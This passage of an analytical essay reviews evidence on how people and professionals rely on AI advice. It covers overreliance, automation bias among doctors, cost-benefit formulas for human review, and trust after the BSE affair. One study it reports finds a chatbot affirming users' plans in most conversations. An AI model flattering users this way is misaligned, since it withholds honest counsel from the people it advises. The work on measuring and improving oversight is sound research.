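The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The overestimate may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They picked similar numbers at each level of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that handles everyday questions well would expect better. But this doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a mix of easy and hard questions should have made the wrong answers easier to pick out.

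In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

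Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and gave the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Clinicians who departed from Meehl's formulas also lost accuracy.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, so users probably overrate them less on questions like these. But that doesn't mean users have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes, and a stronger model's errors could well be harder to notice.

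### Advice that was wrong by design

People can also decline to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI changes how often they do. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

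In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with stored wrong answers. In the second experiment, the two groups declined 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

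| Set-up | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment rule repeated at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Rule repeated, AI answer shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

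Where the researchers stated the payment rule only once, they also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it among unpaid participants, and 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it among paid participants.

The loss of right answers is more troubling than the headline result, the fall in "I don't know" answers, which isn't very worrying by itself. Unpaid participants lost nothing by guessing, so they might as well have copied the AI's answer. In the top row of the table, participants without AI gave 28 right answers, 55 wrong answers and 17 "I don't know" answers per 100 questions. With AI, the figures were 10 right, 89 wrong and 1 "I don't know". Of the 34 extra wrong answers, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced an answer that would have been right.

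Payment helped somewhat. When the rule was repeated at every question, paid participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and answered more questions correctly. They still did far worse than people who had no AI. On the figures in the fourth row, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 3 cents, compared with base pay of 30 pence for taking part.

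### What experiments with wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these results can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, since whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person knows about the tool, and the participants had no way of knowing that this one was very unreliable on film details. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Anyone who had trusted those models as readily would have done quite well.

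Someone who always follows an AI that is right 95% of the time does very well overall, but an experiment that used only the other 5% of answers would record her as falling for wrong advice every time. Such experiments show that most people don't notice when an AI errs, but not how often this happens in normal use. To learn whether people follow right answers more readily than wrong ones, researchers have to give them both.

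Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which used GPT-4o according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the chatbot gave the right answer.

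According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter's summary of the results, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the results as showing that people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

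Surrender can still pay. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and people react to it in the same way whatever its overall record, having it available raises their accuracy when

25 × *a* > 15 × (1 − *a*)

which is true whenever *a* is above 37.5%. Most people who use a current chatbot for puzzles like these would therefore gain from it, even if they never caught a mistake.

The balance was less favourable in an investment experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome, and earned more for better decisions (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of good choices by a little over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30. By the same calculation, a chatbot would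 need to promote the better fund about 60% of the time to break even.

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports on a study of 3,700 participants in which bad advice cut good choices from 64% to 34%. If 64% would have chosen well alone, then 36% would have chosen badly, and good advice led more than half of that group to choose well. Bad advice misled nearly half of those who would have chosen well. So people were only slightly more willing to follow good advice than bad. Even that difference may not show discernment, because people who were about to choose badly may have been less sure of themselves and so easier to sway.

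Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience with a particular AI. They used 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, which students in a trial run had got right only 47% of the time. Each participant discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. When nobody told participants the correct answers, an AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded them 38% of the time, and one that had been wrong in all four persuaded them 48% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so participants had not learned from the earlier bad arguments to distrust the AI.

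These are hard questions, and an AI told to defend a wrong answer will argue for it more forcefully than one that has made a mistake. But a user in this position would be no more likely to reject advice from a model that was always wrong than from one that was always right.

### Chatbots in patients' hands

Medical advice is harder to study, because the user has to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on what the patient should do in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the patient ought to consider. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario and decided what to do, using GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever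 they would normally use at home. The last group mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and participants did so about 43% of the time whether or not they had a chatbot.

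In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost because no relevant condition came up, and the other 34 or so were lost after one had.

The early losses occurred partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information, and in nine of these the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

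The later losses bear more directly on whether users can recognise good advice. A chatbot suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of its suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

These participants often ignored good advice, whereas those in the film experiments followed bad advice. Users who can't tell good advice from bad will make both kinds of mistake, but the form of the answers may explain why the two groups differed. The film model had instructions to answer briefly, so people saw a single answer and took it. The medical chatbots tended to offer several possibilities, and people lacked the knowledge to choose between them.

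The participants were acting out someone else's illness. A real patient knows more about her symptoms than a written scenario contains and has more reason to pay attention. The models are also old. A newer one that asked better questions could recover much of what was lost early on, but it would help less with the later losses unless it also made clear which possibility mattered most.

The most useful result for a regulator is that other tests failed to predict these problems. Bean and colleagues compared the trial results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and had little relation to how well people did with the model. Language models acting as patients also did better than real people. Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO also come from simulated patients, so they may not carry over to real ones.

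### Disliking AI and following it anyway

Many people say they distrust AI, but that may not protect them from its mistakes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that what people say about AI is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

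*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian news site, describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned person or AI, and could change the amount. Musso and Kappes (2023) had earlier presented two experiments in which 716 people did this over 26 or 32 rounds.

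The AI's advice influenced people about as much as a person's did, even though they said they preferred a human adviser. In one of the three experiments, people who trusted AI less in general were keener to have a human adviser, but were no less influenced by the AI advice they received. The psychologists didn't test whether the advice was good. If it was, people were sensible to ignore their dislike of AI.

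Attitudes and behaviour can also differ in the other direction. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

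People rated the AI much more highly than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations on trustworthiness and 0.98 on rationality. Yet they promised to donate £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The AI could still have had an effect, since the figures are compatible with it having lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, relative to no advice.

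The AI's agreeableness probably explains much of this. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. An adviser that adopts the user's view won't change many decisions, even if the user admires it. There is also no correct amount to donate, so the study can't show whether people would have followed wrong advice from the AI.

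People who reject an AI's advice may still be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which disagreement from an AI was linked to lower confidence, especially among those who rejected its advice. AI advice raised confidence in the film experiments, but many people in those experiments had no firm answer of their own for it to contradict.

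Regulators can't use surveys of trust to work out how many people are being misled by AI advice. Gallup found that few Americans have much confidence in AI's financial expertise, but AI could still strongly influence those who ask it for advice.

### What helps users

In the investment experiment, Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in their choice. This disclosure, a common remedy for conflicts of interest, did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Paid human advisers were significantly less effective at steering people than the chatbot.

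*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on health misinformation by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Each of the 477 participants asked a supposed new health assistant one question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small icon warning of possible errors didn't reduce their trust. A button that let them check the answer against evidence reduced trust, but only among those who clicked it.

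Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. But hardly anyone checks the sources behind Google's AI summaries, so people might use such a button less outside the experiment. Those who clicked may also have already been more sceptical. And since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether people keep trusting a true answer after checking it, as they should with a good verification tool.

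Feedback made a large difference in Jones and colleagues' study. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Trust started high and fell as people saw the AI make mistakes. This suggests that the tenant could test the chatbot before asking about her deposit, using a few questions about local tenancy law whose answers she can look up. The woman with the rash can't easily do the same, because she may not find out for months whether she has lupus, and her diagnosis will give her only one answer to check the chatbot against.

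Higher stakes also seem to make people more careful. The payments in the film experiments were tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do more. People asking about their own health or savings already have plenty at stake, so they may be more careful than the participants were. But being careful is of limited use if they can't check the answer, and paid participants with AI still got fewer answers right than unpaid participants without it.

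Developers could help by making a model's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". They then simulated a model that used such phrases only when its internal confidence was low. To do this, they kept only the participants' ratings where the wording matched the internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

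The participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, though. They knew that the model was probably wrong, but they had to choose an answer and didn't know a better one. Outside an experiment, someone who learns that the model is unsure can often ask a professional instead.

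## Whether review by professionals catches AI errors

Doctors, lawyers and officials should be better at noticing AI errors than the people they advise, because they know more about their subjects, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Many rules and professional policies assume that these professionals will notice the errors. The American Medical Association, for example, insists that humans must stay in the loop when AI is used in patient care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

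A reviewer can approve a wrong AI answer or replace a correct one with a wrong one. The second mistake matters more as AI improves, because more of the answers under review are correct.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect contrary information. Psychologists first studied it mostly in aviation. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. People also make the opposite error and overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. A radiologist can accept a false mark on a scan or miss a tumour that the software left unmarked.

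The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Those failures tend to be unusual and difficult, so the operator needs more skill than before. But she gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep her skills up. She also spends much of her time watching for rare events, which is exhausting.

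If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, its reviewer has about one error to find in every 50. Developers probably fix the obvious errors first, so the remaining ones may well be errors the reviewer would have made too.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The reason may be that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so AI is now better than people at many more tasks.

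An early chatbot trial fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, the doctors with GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than the others (76% against 74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

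Doctors have since done better with AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested 70 clinicians, who diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarizes these trials, notes that doctors still did not clearly beat the AI alone. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will also be better than doctors and AI together.

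### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's original recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

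The doctors with the real recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with the altered ones did so in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group was right on about 62% of the altered cases, so wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy but the doctors still got most of those cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some of these doctors may never have seen the bad advice.

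The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the altered advice left doctors worse off than they would have been with no advice. A model that was wrong in half of its cases would also be unusually bad. With a much better model, doctors would encounter fewer errors but might stop looking for them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial of similar design. In it, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a green, amber or red light rating the accuracy of each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors given this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

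This is encouraging, because the lights drew the doctors' attention to the doubtful cases. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they may make the same natural errors.

### Review with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model made on its own. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After choosing an answer, the doctor saw the AI's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then made a final choice.

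The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts also show how they did as reviewers of the AI:

| Doctor's final answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI alone was right on 644 of the 736 occasions, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors but rejected 67 of its right answers, so their review reduced the number of right answers by 36. In all 31 corrections, the doctor had chosen the right answer before seeing the AI's. On the 44 occasions when the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, no doctor found the right answer by reading the citations.

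Doctors relied heavily on whether a citation seemed to support the AI. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI, but in 2 of 25 cases where they didn't. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk because a cited passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer.

The doctors' caution also led to errors. In cases where they saw no supporting citation and only the doctor or the AI was right, the AI was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times. The doctors kept 23 of their 25 right answers but adopted only 17 of the AI's 50. They would have done better to follow the AI even when its citations looked irrelevant.

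The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The questions came from public exam collections that the model may have seen in training, and the researchers used only questions for which the system had rated its retrieved evidence as sufficient. Doctors seeing a patient also have information that no written question contains. But on questions like these, where the doctors and the AI had the same information, the doctors were poor at judging when to overrule the AI.

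### Whether doctors lose skill

Working with AI might also make reviewers less able to work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen but used it only on some days.

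The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, gives reasons to doubt that AI alone caused the fall in detection. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. He also questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

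Two other figures from the study support his caution. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients but say the extra procedures could have affected the result.

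Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies before that period, 31.5% during it and 30.0% after it. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the result is also compatible with a fall to about 23%.

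Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI did cause the Polish doctors' decline, they may have searched less carefully while they were used to having help, and recovered later. That would be a problem on any day when the software failed, but a smaller one than a lasting loss of skill. The evidence on experienced doctors is therefore mixed, and neither study followed people who had trained with AI from the start, the group Bainbridge's argument gives most reason to worry about.

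### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for professionals and AI working together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI.

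*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

In a breast screening trial, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which fits the 44% fall in workload the trial measured.

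This division of labour assigned the second radiologist to the cases where she was most likely to find cancer. In the records examined in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in the Swedish trial gave 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected a score of 10. The arrangement also kept a radiologist on every case. She still looked for cancer herself, rather than spending her day checking the software for mistakes, so she kept practising the skill she would need if it failed.

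The danger was that a low score would lead a lone radiologist to miss a cancer. In the same records, only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings ("interval cancers") had scored 10. The trial tested for this danger by counting interval cancers, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a large increase.

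The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and Sánchez notes that it also doesn't establish how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It shows that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists, but it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that. Its radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that if the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI seems to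 have increased detection slightly, though the confidence intervals overlap.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, each error costs 10,000, and a review costs 50. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors saves

0.02 × 0.60 × 10,000 = 120

per case, so the review pays for itself with 70 to spare. But if she also overturns 5% of the AI's right answers, and each of these new errors costs 10,000 as well, she adds a loss of

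0.98 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 490

per case. The review now does harm, at a net cost of 420 per case. She catches most of the AI's errors and may look very good in an audit that counts only those.

In general, let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, *o* the share of its right answers that she overturns, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of a review. Reviewing is worthwhile when

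*e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *o* × *L* > *k*

Even if review costs nothing, it helps only when *c* / *o* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, *o* is the share of its right answers that she overturns, and *e* is the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, *c* must be more than 49 times *o*. The dermatology doctors corrected 34% of the AI's errors and overturned 10% of its right answers, a ratio of about 3. Their AI was wrong 12.5% of the time, so they needed a ratio above 7 for their review to help.

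The required ratio rises as the AI improves, from 9 at an error rate of 10% to 99 at 1%. If a hospital keeps the same reviewers while its AI gets better, they may eventually do more harm than good, even if none of them has become worse at the job.

### Which cases to review

For the reviewer who overturns 5% of right answers, the formula gives a threshold of about 8.5%. She should review a case only if the AI's chance of being wrong on it is higher than that. Many cases can be above the threshold even when the AI's average error rate is 2%.

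Suppose the AI's stated confidence, or its record on similar cases, picks out a tenth of the caseload on which it is wrong 14% of the time. On the rest it is then wrong about 0.7% of the time. The same reviewer has very different effects on the two groups:

| | Saved by corrections | Lost by overturning | Cost of review | Net effect per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful tenth | 840 | 430 | 50 | +360 |
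| Other nine-tenths | 40 | 497 | 50 | −507 |

If she reviews only the doubtful tenth of cases, the institution gains 360 on each of them, or 36 per case across the whole caseload. This requires a signal that separates doubtful cases from safe ones. The institution should also send a small random sample of the other cases to experts and give them enough time to establish the right answer. Otherwise it would never learn that a change in its patients or a new version of the model had made those cases unsafe.

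A reviewer's disagreement can also lead to a further check instead of a new answer. In the original example, the reviewer disagrees with the AI on 6.1% of cases (1.2% where she is right and 4.9% where she is wrong). If each disagreement leads to a test that costs 500 and settles the matter, testing costs about 30 per case, averaged over all cases. Her correct disagreements still save 120 per case, so after paying 50 for her time, the institution gains about 40 per case, even though she is wrong in four-fifths of her disagreements.

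Similarly, the doctor treating the woman with the rash can order the blood test if he disagrees with her chatbot. Further checking is much less useful when it is almost as burdensome as the error, or when no better test exists.

### Who should review them

Reviewers need to correct many more AI answers than they wrongly overturn, and experience helps with this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that juniors and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

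These results suggest that senior staff should review at least the doubtful cases, though institutions may be tempted to give review to junior staff because it looks like routine work. Juniors may not know when the AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. It improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26, and both groups reported more influence from it than the remaining students did.

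Reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's. This takes longer, but in the dermatology study the doctors caught an error only when they had already found the right answer themselves. It helps even more if the reviewer has information the AI lacked, such as findings from a physical examination.

Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn of "fictional human oversight", in which an organisation names a reviewer but doesn't give her the time, evidence or authority to challenge the AI. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, says that agreeing with the AI can feel safer, because a doctor who wrongly overrules it will have to defend that choice.

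A hospital or regulator can test how well its reviewers catch AI errors by mixing past cases with known answers into their work, some with a wrong AI answer attached. It can then count how many errors they correct and how many right answers they overturn. The planted cases would also give reviewers some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away. A medicines agency that reviews AI-produced safety analyses could do this with old applications for drugs whose side effects are now well known. It would then learn which staff improve on the AI, and on which kinds of question.

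## How trust falls after expert advice fails

A medicines agency can test its reviewers on old cases and count their mistakes, but the public usually hears of an adviser's mistakes one at a time, often from the news, and must decide each time how much less to trust the adviser. People can overreact and give up advice that is still better than their own judgement, or underreact and keep following a source that doesn't deserve their trust.

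### How far one error should lower trust

Suppose an adviser has answered 95 of 100 questions correctly. If she gets the next one wrong, her record falls from 95% to 94.1%. One more error hardly matters, because you already expected her to be wrong now and then.

Now suppose you have never dealt with the adviser before. You think it 90% likely that she is good, meaning that she is wrong 2% of the time, and 10% likely that she is poor and wrong 30% of the time. Overall you expect her to be right about 95% of the time, as with the first adviser. Then she gets an answer wrong. The chance that she is poor is now

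(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.048 ≈ 63%

and you should expect her next answer to be right only about 80% of the time.

The same error can justify a tiny loss of trust or a large one, depending on whether you already know how good the adviser is or are still finding out. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is usually still finding out.

Economists have applied a model of this kind to food scares. It predicts that a scare will make shoppers much more suspicious of the supplier involved if they think some suppliers are far more reliable than others. *Risk perception and consumer trust after a food scare* (Böcker and Albrecht, 2001) tested this prediction with a hypothetical case of listeriosis and found no support for it. People's views of listeriosis itself had by far the largest effect on their trust. The model is therefore a poor description of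 how shoppers actually behave, though it is still a guide to how a reasonable person would respond.

An error should reduce trust in an adviser much more if she claimed to be nearly certain than if she admitted doubt. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an adviser is overconfident. When she says she is 99% sure, she will be wrong 1% of the time if she is calibrated and, say, 20% of the time if she is overconfident. One error at that level of confidence raises the chance that she is overconfident from 10% to 69%. When she says she is 70% sure, she will be wrong 30% of the time if she is calibrated and, say, 40% of the time if she is overconfident, so one error raises the chance only to 13%.

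### British beef and BSE

Vets first identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the Chief Medical Officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

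Lord Phillips's public inquiry report, *The BSE Inquiry* (2000), concluded that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk to people was remote. That belief had some basis, since a similar disease in sheep had never been known to infect anyone. But for years officials cited Southwood's provisional opinion as though it were established science, and they usually left out his warning. In a Commons debate on the inquiry (Hansard, 2001), a speaker quoted Phillips's view that the government's presentation had aimed at "sedation" and complained that ministers had not trusted the public to understand uncertainty.

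Beef sales fell sharply, then recovered. Household purchases fell 19%, from 19,561 tonnes in the four weeks before 10 March 1996 to 15,893 tonnes in the four weeks before 22 September, according to figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1996). Beef sales tend to drop in summer, though. By 1998 people were buying meat again, a spokesman for the Meat and Livestock Commission told The Independent.

Trust in the government's advice is harder to trace. *How now, mad‐cow?* (Smith, Young and Gibson, 1999) reports a survey of 50 meat eaters in central Scotland that happened to take place just before the announcement. The researchers questioned all 50 again within three days and found that their trust in sources of information had fallen. The sample is tiny, but researchers rarely manage to question the same people just before and just after a failure.

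ARK (1998), a research centre run by two universities, published a survey on whom people in Northern Ireland would believe about BSE. Only 7% would have had most confidence in a government scientist, compared with 43% for a university scientist. Thirty per cent would have had *least* confidence in the government scientist, almost as many as the 37% for newspaper journalists. People apparently still trusted scientists, but not those who worked for the government.

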